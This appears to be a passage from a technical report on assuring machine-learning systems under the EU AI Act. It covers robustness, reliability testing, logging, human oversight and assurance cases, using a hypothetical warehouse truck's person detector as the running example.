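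To show how much context matters, Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. Researchers in one study, on kidney cancer, tested their network with six kinds of adversarial attack, which are small changes designed to cause errors. Researchers in the other, on tuberculosis, trained their network on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both groups used the same performance measure, but a good result in one test would not imply a good result in the other. The comparison is weaker evidence that the two uses require different tests, because it shows only what two research groups chose to study. A hospital might reasonably want both tests for either network.

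Tamponi and colleagues' objection to general standards is more convincing. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and leaves the detail to standards. The European Commission asked the standards bodies for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them, but the work they planned in response was mostly general. Tamponi and colleagues doubted that part 3 of the ISO/IEC series would supply the missing detail. The draft, dated a month after their paper, requires organisations to document the intended conditions of use, the disturbances and the thresholds. It does not specify any of these for a particular product, so two truck makers could both follow it and produce results that buyers could not compare.

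Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards for shared terms and principles, adding field-specific standards that list relevant disturbances, and having the European standards bodies maintain a repository of current test methods. A standard for warehouse trucks could specify the light levels and how much of a person has to be visible, but it would take years to negotiate. The repository could be updated faster, but its newest entries would only be informative, so a maker could ignore them.

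### The Spanish guideline

AESIA's December 2025 guideline gives providers of high-risk systems practical advice on robustness until a European standard is ready. It came out of Spain's pilot "sandbox", a programme in which companies try out the AI Act's requirements together with authorities. The guideline isn't binding, but it goes further than the ISO/IEC series in several ways.

It asks providers to verify both local and global robustness. A global property must hold for all valid inputs, not only those near the images in a test set. This is nearly impossible to prove for the truck, because nobody can specify which combinations of pixels are realistic pictures of a warehouse. AESIA acknowledges that global properties are harder to specify when single features, such as pixels, have no meaning of their own. In its example of a system that recommends employees for promotion, the provider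 finds no suitable formal method and uses statistical and empirical methods instead. In practice, testing the truck for global robustness would have to mean testing it under a broad sample of conditions.

The AI Act requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use. AESIA also advises them to state minimum acceptable values for robustness in the technical documentation, and to plan a response for when they can't guarantee those values, such as alerting a human operator or shutting the system down. For example, if the truck's maker has tested it down to 50 lux, a light sensor could stop the truck below that level.

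AESIA also treats speed as part of robustness and wants tests to run on hardware equivalent to that used in operation. A truck moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 75 centimetres if its detector gives the right answer half a second late. The guideline counts scheduled retraining as continuous learning, so its advice for learning systems applies to the warehouse's detector even though it is retrained only once a week.

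### From robustness to reliability

A robustness test can show that the detector misses 5% of people who are partly hidden in dim light. How much this matters depends on how often the truck meets such people. The operational profile supplies that information, since it describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. If *w*ᵢ is the share of demands that fall into situation *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the probability of failure there, the overall probability of failure per demand is

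*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*p*ₘ.

With invented figures for the truck, the calculation looks like this:

| Situation | Share of demands | Probability of a miss | Contribution to *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good light, fully visible | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Dim light, fully visible | 6% | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| Good light, partly hidden | 3% | 0.005 | 0.00015 |
| Dim light, partly hidden | 1% | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
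| Total | 100% | | 0.00080 |

The truck fails on 1 demand in 1,250, and more than 60% of the failures come from a situation that makes up 1% of demands. If that situation rises to 2% of demands in winter, and the first row's share falls by the same amount, *p* rises to about 0.0013. The truck would then exceed an operator's limit of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, even though its detector had not changed.

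Dong and colleagues apply this idea to machine-learning classifiers, using much smaller regions called cells. Each cell is small enough that all its inputs should have the same correct answer. They use data that represent actual use to estimate how often inputs fall into each cell. To measure local robustness, they sample disturbed inputs within each cell and calculate the share of wrong answers. They then add up these failure rates, weighted by how often inputs fall into each cell, to estimate the classifier's reliability.

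The first test of this method used artificial data, points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average failure rate over the cells was 0.30%, but the weighted rate was 0.49%, because the classifier made most of its mistakes where points were most common. The paper also gives an upper bound of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate. Its formula gives that bound only if the number listed as the variance is actually the standard deviation. If the number is the variance, the bound is about 0.88%.

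Camera images are much harder, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For images from a simulated underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues compressed each image into eight numbers to estimate the operational profile, and evaluated only a random sample of cells. They acknowledge that this approach assumes the data reflect actual use, although developers often collect equal numbers of each type of image for training. It also assumes that the errors in the estimates for different cells are independent. The basic version of the method further assumes that, in a cell with no labelled data, the classifier's most frequent answer is correct. If the truck's detector nearly always overlooked people in such a cell, its misses would count as correct.

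Dong and colleagues' experiment with a wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs shows the risk of pursuing robustness alone. Training on adversarial examples generally makes a network more robust, but here it also cut the network's average precision, a measure of how well it detected the signs, from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. They caution that such a loss can make the system less reliable overall.

The paper estimates the probability of error per image, while the operator cares about errors per encounter with a person. The truck takes many images as it approaches someone, so one missed frame may not matter. But the frames are alike, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss the next. The paper connects per-image errors to per-encounter errors with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a failure of the whole system.

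### Testing without a failure

A simpler approach is to count how often the detector fails when the truck encounters people, without examining how the detector works. Suppose it fails on each encounter, or demand, with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it handles *n* demands in a row correctly is then (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The operator wants to rule out that *p* is 1 in 1,000 or worse. A long run without failures is evidence against this if such a bad truck would rarely manage one. At 95% confidence, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time:

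(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest sufficient number of demands is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up. For *p* = 0.001 this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,995 demands. At 100 demands a day, the truck needs 30 days. For small *p* the answer is close to 3/*p*, so a limit ten times as strict takes ten times as long:

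| Failure probability to rule out | Demands without failure | Time for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 300 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | About 8 years |

The 95% describes the test procedure. It is not the probability that this truck is good enough, which also depends on what the operator had reason to believe before the test.

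A truck that meets the limit can easily fail the test. For example, the truck in the earlier table, with a failure rate of 1 in 1,250, has only about a 9% chance of getting through 2,995 demands without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, its true failure rate would have to be around 1 in 28,000. The operator could plan a longer test of 4,742 demands that tolerates one failure, but has to choose it before testing starts. Extending the test only after seeing a failure gives trucks that exceed the limit another opportunity to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

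The calculation also rests on four assumptions, each of which could fail in the warehouse.

The formula holds only if the demands are independent. If the same dozen workers pass the truck every day in the same clothes, the hundredth encounter with one of them adds little evidence beyond the first, so 2,995 such demands provide less evidence than 2,995 independent ones.

They also have to be representative of later use. Thirty days in July would include no one wearing a winter coat. Even a representative month contains few rare situations. With the shares in the earlier table, only about 30 of the 2,995 demands involve someone partly hidden in dim light, and 30 successes in that situation rule out, at 95% confidence, only a failure rate above 9.5%. The operator may have shown that the truck is reliable overall and still know very little about its reliability in the situations where it is most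 dangerous.

Observers have to notice every failure during the test. A worker who steps out of the way of a truck that didn't see him may not report it, and the truck's log won't show a person it failed to detect. If observers catch only 80% of failures, 2,995 demands with no recorded failures rule out only failure rates of 1 in 800 or higher, instead of 1 in 1,000. The observers also have to be able to stop the truck, because one that fails once in 1,000 demands will fail to detect about three people during the test.

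Finally, the system has to stay the same throughout the test and afterwards. The warehouse replaces its detector after 700 demands.

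## How transparency, logging and human oversight are specified

A test result for the truck applies to one version of its detector, so anyone who relies on the result has to know which version is running. Whether they can find out depends on the truck's transparency. In standards, "transparency" can mean describing to the warehouse what the truck is and can do, explaining an individual stop, or giving an inspector access to the records. A truck can be transparent in one of these senses but not another, for example if it comes with an excellent manual but keeps no log for an accident investigator to examine.

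### Descriptions, explanations and records

ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology* (2025), sorts the information that people may need about an AI system into a taxonomy. It covers the system's social and environmental context, the system as a whole, its models and its datasets. For the truck, this would include the uses the maker rules out and the origin of the training footage. The standard allows for some items being unsuitable for disclosure, such as proprietary source code, and lets organisations weigh costs against benefits, so two makers could use the same taxonomy and tell buyers very different amounts.

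The standard also uses the term "evolutive" for systems whose behaviour can change without an explicit action from the developer. The truck is evolutive because it keeps adding to its map of places where people have stepped out. Weekly retraining is a less clear case. The standard gives continuous learning as an example, but engineers install each retrained version deliberately. Either way, the system's description goes out of date. For example, if the manual lists a 10-metre range for recognising people, that figure may come from a detector the operator replaced months ago.

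A separate document, ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), covers explanations. It defines explainability as the property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. A local explanation covers one output, such as a single stop, while a global explanation covers how the model generally reaches its outputs.

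The specification allows an explanation to give either a rationale, which identifies what actually affected the decision, or a justification, which gives information that would be sufficient for the decision whether or not the system used it. For example, "There was a person in the aisle" justifies a stop, but the detector may have reacted to a yellow vest hanging on a hook beside that person. According to the specification, explanations for end users can also put being easy to understand ahead of being faithful to the system's inner workings. This may suit a worker who wants to know why the truck is blocking the aisle, but an engineer looking for the cause of an error needs the rationale.

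IEEE 7001, published in 2021, specifies transparency separately for each audience. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the five groups in the draft standard: users, the public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the finished standard sets five levels of transparency for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. A buyer could therefore ask for a higher level for investigators than for bystanders.

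prEN 18229-2 is to cover transparency under the EU AI Act. StandICT.eu, a website about technology standards, lists it as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to specify what a truck's manual should contain. References to this series can be outdated because the committee originally planned one document for logging, transparency and human oversight. For example, AESIA's (2025) guideline on human oversight still refers readers to prEN 18229-1, which now covers only logging.

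### What the logging drafts require

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, such as a change in sensor readings, accuracy, security status or data quality. An expected change that fails to occur also counts, for example if the truck is supposed to slow down beside a stack of pallets but keeps its speed.

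Almost anything could be an event under this definition, so the provider has to choose which events to log. The draft bases this choice on the purpose of the logs, which have to help identify situations in which the system could present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor its operation. The provider also sets a level of traceability based on the hazardous situations it has identified. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider has to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its source. How long that takes varies, since someone hit by a truck will probably report it the same day, but a rejected job applicant may take months to discover that software was involved.

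A separate clause covers "continual reassessment of events to log". The international logging draft, ISO/IEC 24970, which CEN put out for comment in November 2025, explains why in its introduction. Developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and what is relevant can change afterwards. At the warehouse, for example, nobody would think in July to record the colour of people's clothing. That information would be useful by December, but a field added then would contain no data for July.

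Events that may indicate a substantial modification are a separate category. The AI Act defines such a modification, roughly, as a change that the first conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. A log can show that a new detector was installed on Monday, or that the truck started working in an outdoor yard, but the assessment documents are needed to show whether the provider had planned for either change. A useful log entry therefore has to refer to those documents.

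The draft's definition of traceability is difficult to apply to learning systems. For Article 12, traceability means that an authority or provider can reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system was operating in conformity with "the version placed on the market". The comparison is simple if the model is locked. But after a year of weekly retraining, the truck's detector is 52 versions away from the original, and an investigator would need a record of every step between them, including the tests each version passed.

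prEN 18229-1 lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, which means that some or all of its content becomes a requirement for anyone following the European standard. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes the division of labour. ISO and IEC supply the technical foundation, and the European document connects it to the AI Act, including the annex needed for a presumption of conformity. In June 2026 the international text had reached its final-draft stage.

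Under the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an organisation considers risk when it decides which events to detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to log. It must justify its criteria in the technical documentation and specify how the system handles failures, such as a full log memory. A typical log entry contains a time, a source, an event code, the data and a severity rating.

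VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists the information that logs must capture under this draft, including error codes, severity, the steps taken to recover from an error, timestamps and component identifiers. The list does not include model versions. A component identifier such as "person detector" would be the same every week, so an operator who logged only that identifier could not tell which week's version of the detector was running.

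### A log entry for the truck

Suppose a worker reports that the truck drove past her without slowing down early on Wednesday, 2 December 2026. To find out which detector made the decision and why, an investigator would need an entry like this one:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 2026-12-02T06:42:17.350+01:00 |
| Source | Truck 1, front camera, person detector |
| Event | Decision on one image |
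| Image | Frame 8841207, fingerprint 5b1e…90d4 |
| Output | Person score 0.31 (truck stops at 0.50 or above) |
| Action | Continue at 1.5 metres per second |
| Model | Version 47, installed 2026-11-30, fingerprint of loaded parameters c27e…3f9a |
| Stored memory | Map of earlier encounters, fingerprint 08d3…b61c |
| Other software | Control software 3.2, settings file 19 |
| Approval | Test report for version 47, change plan section 4 |
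| Human action | None |

The fingerprints matter more than the version number because an engineer can forget to change the number, or an installation can fail and leave the old detector running under the new name. ISO/IEC 12792 defines a digital fingerprint as a sequence of bits that an algorithm generates from a document and that uniquely identifies it. Any modification produces a different fingerprint, so if the truck computes the fingerprint from the parameters it has actually loaded, the entry will reveal either error.

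The investigator first checks that the fingerprint matches the operator's archived copy of version 47. She then runs that copy on the saved image, with the saved map and settings, and should again get a score of 0.31. Next she runs version 46 on the same image. If it scores 0.80, the latest retraining made the detector worse at recognising this worker, but if it scores 0.29, the problem predates that retraining.

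All this works only if the operator has kept the files, because a fingerprint can identify a file but cannot recreate it. Under the 24-hour deletion rule that the workers might have negotiated, the image would already have been deleted by the time of a complaint on Friday. The investigator could still tell from the entry which version made the decision, but could no longer reproduce the decision.

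With online learning, the parameters change after every image. If the detector has 10 million parameters of four bytes each, one copy takes 40 megabytes. Saving every version at ten images a second would take about 23 terabytes over a 16-hour day. The operator could instead save the parameters at the start of the day and every later input in order, then recompute the later versions. This works only if the learning process gives exactly the same result when repeated.

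### Transparency as a claim and as evidence

An assurance case can make a separate claim about transparency, such as "The night supervisor can find out within one minute which detector is running and under what lighting conditions it passed its tests." The evidence could be a trial in which supervisors try to do this. A copy of the manual would be weaker evidence because it shows only that the information exists.

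Transparency also supplies evidence for claims about other properties. Under the CEN draft of ISO/IEC 24970, organisations are expected to use logs to assess whether a system continues to meet its requirements for accuracy, robustness and safety. For example, a claim that version 47 stopped for every person it encountered last week would rest on the log. If the log is unreliable, the claim may still be true, but the case no longer supports it or any other claim that relies on the log. The case therefore needs supporting claims that the log's clock is right, that nobody has altered the log and that it is complete.

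Completeness is the hardest property of the truck's log to show, because the log leaves out anyone the detector misses. One miss in 700 encounters would appear as 699 successes in 699 encounters. The draft allows log entries from observers outside the system, so a ceiling camera could supply the missing encounter. The camera would need a different detector from the truck's, or it might miss the same people.

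### How human oversight is specified

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) explains that providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its outputs, reject or override them, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as overtrust in AI outputs.

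The European draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for comment in Germany until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. DIN's table of contents for the draft shows that it distinguishes retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The table also lists separate clauses on reaction time and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

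Reaction time needs its own clause, as the truck example shows. At 1.5 metres per second, the truck takes two seconds to reach a person who steps out 3 metres ahead. If the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice and press the stop button, the truck has 75 centimetres left in which to brake. If the person steps out 2 metres ahead, the truck reaches them in 1.3 seconds, before the supervisor has pressed the button. Continuous monitoring would not be an adequate safeguard in that case, however well trained the supervisor was.

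The truck can raise an alert when its detector is unsure, but nothing triggers one when the detector confidently overlooks someone. The TechDispatch (2025) report on human oversight, from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists as flawed the assumption that automated systems will hand control to humans in atypical situations. Retrospective review can find such misses and correct the labels before Monday's retraining, but it comes too late to protect the person in the aisle. Reviewers would also have to watch all the footage, because the log would lead them only to people the detector had found.

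The draft also sets requirements for functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output, or put the system into a safe state. The truck's operator cannot reverse a collision the way a bank can reverse a loan decision, so overriding and stopping matter most. The safe state for a warehouse truck is usually standing still, though perhaps not where it would block a fire exit.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* is also at the final-draft stage. It covers human control and monitoring over the whole life cycle, but because it is guidance, it contains little that an auditor can check conformity against.

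### Whether overseers and explanations catch errors

These rules assume that a person who can correct an error will often notice it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. For each X-ray, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

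| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. This is a problem for any safeguard that consists of a second person checking the same output, because two reviewers who have both seen the system's answer may make the same mistake even if they never speak to each other. The AI Act requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications separately, and prEN 18229-3 includes a clause on keeping reviewers independent.

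Explanations might help people notice when a system has reached its answer for a bad reason. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues examined this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 American clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased models, these parts were irrelevant to the disease.

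Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from the ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. Predictions from the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, but the 95% confidence interval for that improvement ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, which is compatible with either no benefit or a modest one. Clinicians trained to read such explanations might have done better.

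Both experiments used medical images and planted errors, so their percentages do not apply to a warehouse. The results still make it unreasonable to assume that a supervisor catches nearly every failure. The detector in the earlier example fails on 1 demand in 1,250. If a supervisor catches 90% of these failures in time, the truck and supervisor together fail on 1 demand in 12,500. If the supervisor catches only 20%, they fail on about 1 in 1,560, which is hardly better than the truck alone.

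An assurance case that relies on the supervisor therefore needs a measured catch rate, and prEN 18229-3 has a clause on testing for automation bias. To show a rate above 90% with 95% confidence, the supervisor must catch 29 failures in a row, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. At 100 demands a day, the truck fails about once every 12.5 days, so collecting 29 real failures would take about a year, during which the detector would go through 52 versions. The operator could instead plant 29 simulated failures in a day, but a supervisor who sees that many in one shift is likely to be more alert than one who has watched the truck work perfectly for almost two weeks.

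## How an assurance case is built from these properties

An assurance case has to connect separate items of evidence (test results, logs and a supervisor's measured catch rate) to one claim, such as that the truck stops for people in this warehouse. An international standard specifies the parts of such a case, and a method from the University of York can be used to produce them for a machine-learning component.

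### What ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 requires

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is the general standard for assurance cases. Under its current edition, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), a case consists of a top-level claim with its support, a set of evidence items, and a report that introduces the case to readers.

A claim can be supported by a reference to an item of evidence or by an inference from other claims, each of which also needs support. A placeholder can stand in for an argument that nobody has written yet, but it leaves the case incomplete. Authors can attach context, such as definitions, assumptions and references to documents, to any claim or argument.

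Each evidence item has four parts: the artefact, its scope, its uncertainty and its assumptions. If the artefact is a test report on version 47 of the truck's detector, the scope is that version in this warehouse. The uncertainty includes the margin of error and how far readers can trust the testers. One assumption might be that the test images resemble those the detector will process next week.

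The standard also requires a mechanism to help ensure that every name in the case refers to one clearly defined thing or is a declared parameter. "The detector" is therefore too vague if a truck's operator retrains the detector every week. The author could write "version 47" instead. The author could also make the version number a parameter, but the evidence would then have to hold for every version the parameter allows. A claim can also have an end date. The standard's example is a security certificate that is valid until a set date, and a claim about version 47 could end on the Monday when version 48 replaces it.

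The standard does not prescribe a notation or set requirements for the quality of the contents, so a case with the required structure but poor evidence could conform to it. Older references may suggest a broader scope because the abstract of the edition it replaced, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), mentions minimum requirements for both structure and contents.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

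The York method, AMLAS, gives engineers a procedure for producing those contents. Its main documents are *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) and a journal article, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The article's example is a detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car.

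AMLAS has six stages, and each ends with an argument pattern, which is a template in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks in curly brackets, such as "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". The team fills in the blanks and attaches its evidence. Patterns save work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

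| Stage | What goes in | What evidence comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the learned component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Safety requirements for the component | Measurable requirements for the model; results of checking them | The model's requirements preserve the intent of the component's |
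| 3. Data | Requirements for the model | Data requirements with a justification; three datasets; a log of how the team made them; results of checking them | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model |
| 4. Model learning | Requirements for the model; development data; internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | The way the team developed the model is sufficient |
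| 5. Verification | Requirements for the model; the model; verification data | Verification results and log | The model meets each requirement |
| 6. Deployment | The model; safety requirements and descriptions of the system; realistic scenarios | Integration test results; a log of expected errors (2021) or of deployment assumptions (2025) | The component still meets its safety requirements in the working system |

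**Scoping** begins with the whole system. Paterson and colleagues consider how many camera frames the car receives as it approaches a stop sign and the distance it needs to brake. They conclude that the detector must find the sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres.

Other safeguards can make these requirements less strict. If the truck also had a laser scanner that stopped it in front of any obstacle, its camera could be allowed to miss more people. The pattern assumes that the safety engineers have derived the component's requirements correctly. Evidence for that assumption belongs in the case for the whole vehicle.

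**Safety requirements** for the model must include at least one for performance and one for robustness. For the stop-sign detector, the performance requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are false and how well it locates the signs. The robustness requirement is that the score stays at or above 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, objects in front of the sign and damage to the sign.

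A case can easily go wrong in this translation. Suppose that every test frame contains one stop sign within 80 metres, and that a detector finds and perfectly locates 90% of the signs with no false reports. Its average precision is 0.90, which meets the model's performance requirement, but the car needs it to find 95% of the signs. Paterson and colleagues say that a team has to show that its threshold satisfies all the component's requirements. They also say that a single number is rarely enough for safety, which their own example supports.

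**Data** requirements concern relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The truck's images should come from a camera at the right height, cover every aisle and season, have correct labels, and include enough people in rare positions such as kneeling. Complete coverage is rarely possible. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, count 16,856 combinations of 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. The team therefore has to identify and justify the gaps.

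How the data is labelled also matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists decided the labels together instead of by majority vote.

**Model learning** usually produces many candidate models, and the developers use the internal test data to choose one. They might have to choose between a detector that misses fewer people and one that causes fewer false stops, and they record their reasons in the development log. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a system that brakes for pedestrians. One lesson was that the formula for ranking candidates contains such trade-offs, so the project team has to agree on it.

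**Verification** should be independent of development. The verifiers collect their own data, look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and keep the data from the developers, who might otherwise fix the model's errors on those images without improving it on similar ones. AMLAS accepts tests, formal proofs or both, as long as at least one test or proof covers each requirement. The verifiers deliberately include many hard cases, so the miss rate on their data is not an estimate of the miss rate in use, and the truck's case also needs a test on representative encounters.

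During **deployment**, the team puts the model into the working system and repeats tests on the actual hardware. It also lists the assumptions behind the earlier evidence and arranges to monitor them. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, so the car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark.

Deployment can also require the team to return to scoping. Paterson and colleagues report that a system for diagnosing prostate cancer had a hazard nobody had identified at the design stage. The system could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue.

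AMLAS is mainly for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it goes into use. Each weekly version of the truck's detector, taken separately, fits this description. Hawkins and colleagues require the deployment stage to be repeated for every update, but a retrained detector also has new training data and new parameters, so much of the evidence from stages 3 to 5 would also need to be renewed every week. With online learning, there is no pause between updates in which to do this. Paterson and colleagues list how to keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life as an open question.

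Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to build a safety case for the braking system, and they believe this was the first comprehensive use of the method by people who hadn't developed it. They counted 34 artefacts in the process, and the safety case was large even though they had kept the operating conditions to a minimum. Their project shows that outsiders can complete the method, but not whether it prevents accidents, because the system runs only in a simulator.

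### The truck's assurance case

The method could produce the following case for the truck in the week beginning 30 November 2026. The figures are invented. Each indented line belongs to the claim above it, and "V47" marks assumptions specific to version 47 of the detector.

- **Claim 1:** The truck stops for people in this warehouse, with at most 1 failure in 1,000 encounters.
  - Context: The current floor plan, a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and lighting of 50 to 200 lux.
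  - Assumption: The site's risk assessment was right to accept this limit.
  - Argument: The truck fails if the detector misses someone or if the truck doesn't stop after a detection. The claims below limit both.
  - **Claim 2 (braking):** After a detection, the truck fails to stop in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters.
    - Evidence: 30,000 test stops without a failure.
    - Assumption: The truck's brakes are in the same condition as the tested ones.
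  - **Claim 3 (performance):** Version 47 misses the person in at most 8 of 10,000 encounters.
    - Context: A "miss" means that the detector does not report the person in time for the truck to stop.
    - Evidence: A replay of 3,744 recorded encounters from this warehouse, without a miss.
    - Assumption: The recordings are representative of this week's encounters.
    - Assumption (V47): None of the recordings was in the training data for version 47.
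    - Assumption (V47): Version 47 gives the same outputs on the truck's computer as on the test computer.
  - **Claim 4 (robustness):** Version 47 misses at most 1% of people in dim light, 1% of people whose bodies are up to 60% hidden, and 1% when both apply.
    - Context: "Dim" means close to 50 lux.
    - Evidence: 299 staged encounters in each of these three conditions, without a miss.
    - Assumption (V47): Version 47 reacts to the dummies in these tests as it would to people.
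    - Assumption (V47): Version 47 does no worse between the tested levels of light and obstruction than at those levels.
  - **Claim 5 (deployment):** The truck is running version 47 and stops if the light falls below 50 lux.
    - Evidence: The fingerprint of the loaded parameters in the log, and a test of the light sensor.
    - Assumption: The log and the sensor keep working all week.

The numbers of encounters come from the formula for tests without failures, at 95% confidence for each claim. Collecting 3,744 new encounters would take the truck more than 37 days, but a computer can replay recordings much faster, so the operator could run this test before each Monday's installation. A critic should ask whether the recordings came from the truck's own log, because that log omits the people its detector missed.

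A detector can satisfy claim 3 and still violate claim 4. The one in the earlier reliability table fails in 1 of 1,250 encounters overall, which would satisfy claim 3, but it misses 5% of partly hidden people in dim light, which would violate claim 4.

Claim 4 also shows how much the mix of encounters can change. Claims 2 and 3 together allow 9 failures in 10,000 encounters, so claim 1 allows only 1 more. Suppose the detector misses 1% of people in difficult conditions, and the share of encounters in such conditions rises by one percentage point. This can add 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, which is the whole margin. If winter brings a larger change, the case no longer supports claim 1.

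The last V47 assumption could be wrong, because a neural-network detector that copes with 50 lux and 200 lux may still fail at 120. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance and is safe at every tested value except three separate points. The operator could test more light levels. It could also run the replay on the truck's computer, which would replace the assumption about that computer with evidence.

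On 7 December, version 48 replaces version 47. The four marked assumptions, claims 3 and 4, and the test reports for those claims then refer to a detector that is no longer in use. The brake tests are unaffected.

### Conformity with a standard as evidence

The truck's case doesn't cite any standard, although its maker may follow several. If the maker replaced the replay test with its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, supporting claim 3 would also require an argument that any organisation with a certified management system produces detectors that miss at most 8 people in 10,000 encounters. No such argument is available, because certified organisations choose their own test criteria.

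Conformity can also fall short when a standard is about safety. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Borg and colleagues point out that a system that meets it can still be hazardous if it perceives its surroundings poorly. If the truck's detector overlooks a kneeling worker because it saw too few kneeling people in training, every part may be working as designed. A separate car industry standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases.

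A product standard can come closer to showing the property. For example, a standard could require a truck to stop for a dummy in 100 out of 100 runs. A certificate would then imply that the truck had passed, but the evidence for the claim would be the test result, which covers only the tested version and conditions. At 95% confidence, 100 successes rule out only failure rates above about 3%, while the operator's limit is 0.1%.

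Conformity to a standard is most useful as evidence about how the team obtained its other evidence. In AMLAS, verification results show that the model meets its requirements, while separate arguments support confidence in the data and the learning process. An audit of the rule that keeps test recordings away from developers would support the assumption that no test recordings were in the training data for version 47. A recognised standard for measuring light could support the choice of test method. ISO/IEC/IEEE list standards among the documents that can serve as evidence.

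The EU's presumption of conformity doesn't change this, because it doesn't affect how many people a detector misses.

### Cases for fairness and other ethical goals

The structure of claims, arguments and evidence works for any property, so researchers have also applied it to ethics. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 92 studies and found new patterns emerging for machine-learning systems, including some for ethical requirements. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists PRAISE, a method for ethics assurance, alongside AMLAS.

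In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) extend the method to goals such as sustainability, accountability, fairness and explainability. They think documents such as model cards, which summarise a model's performance and intended uses, are useful but far from enough, because developers also need to reflect on values throughout a project. They also think a case lacks moral legitimacy unless the people affected take part, and that this participation helps answer the suspicion that a company is using ethics for publicity.

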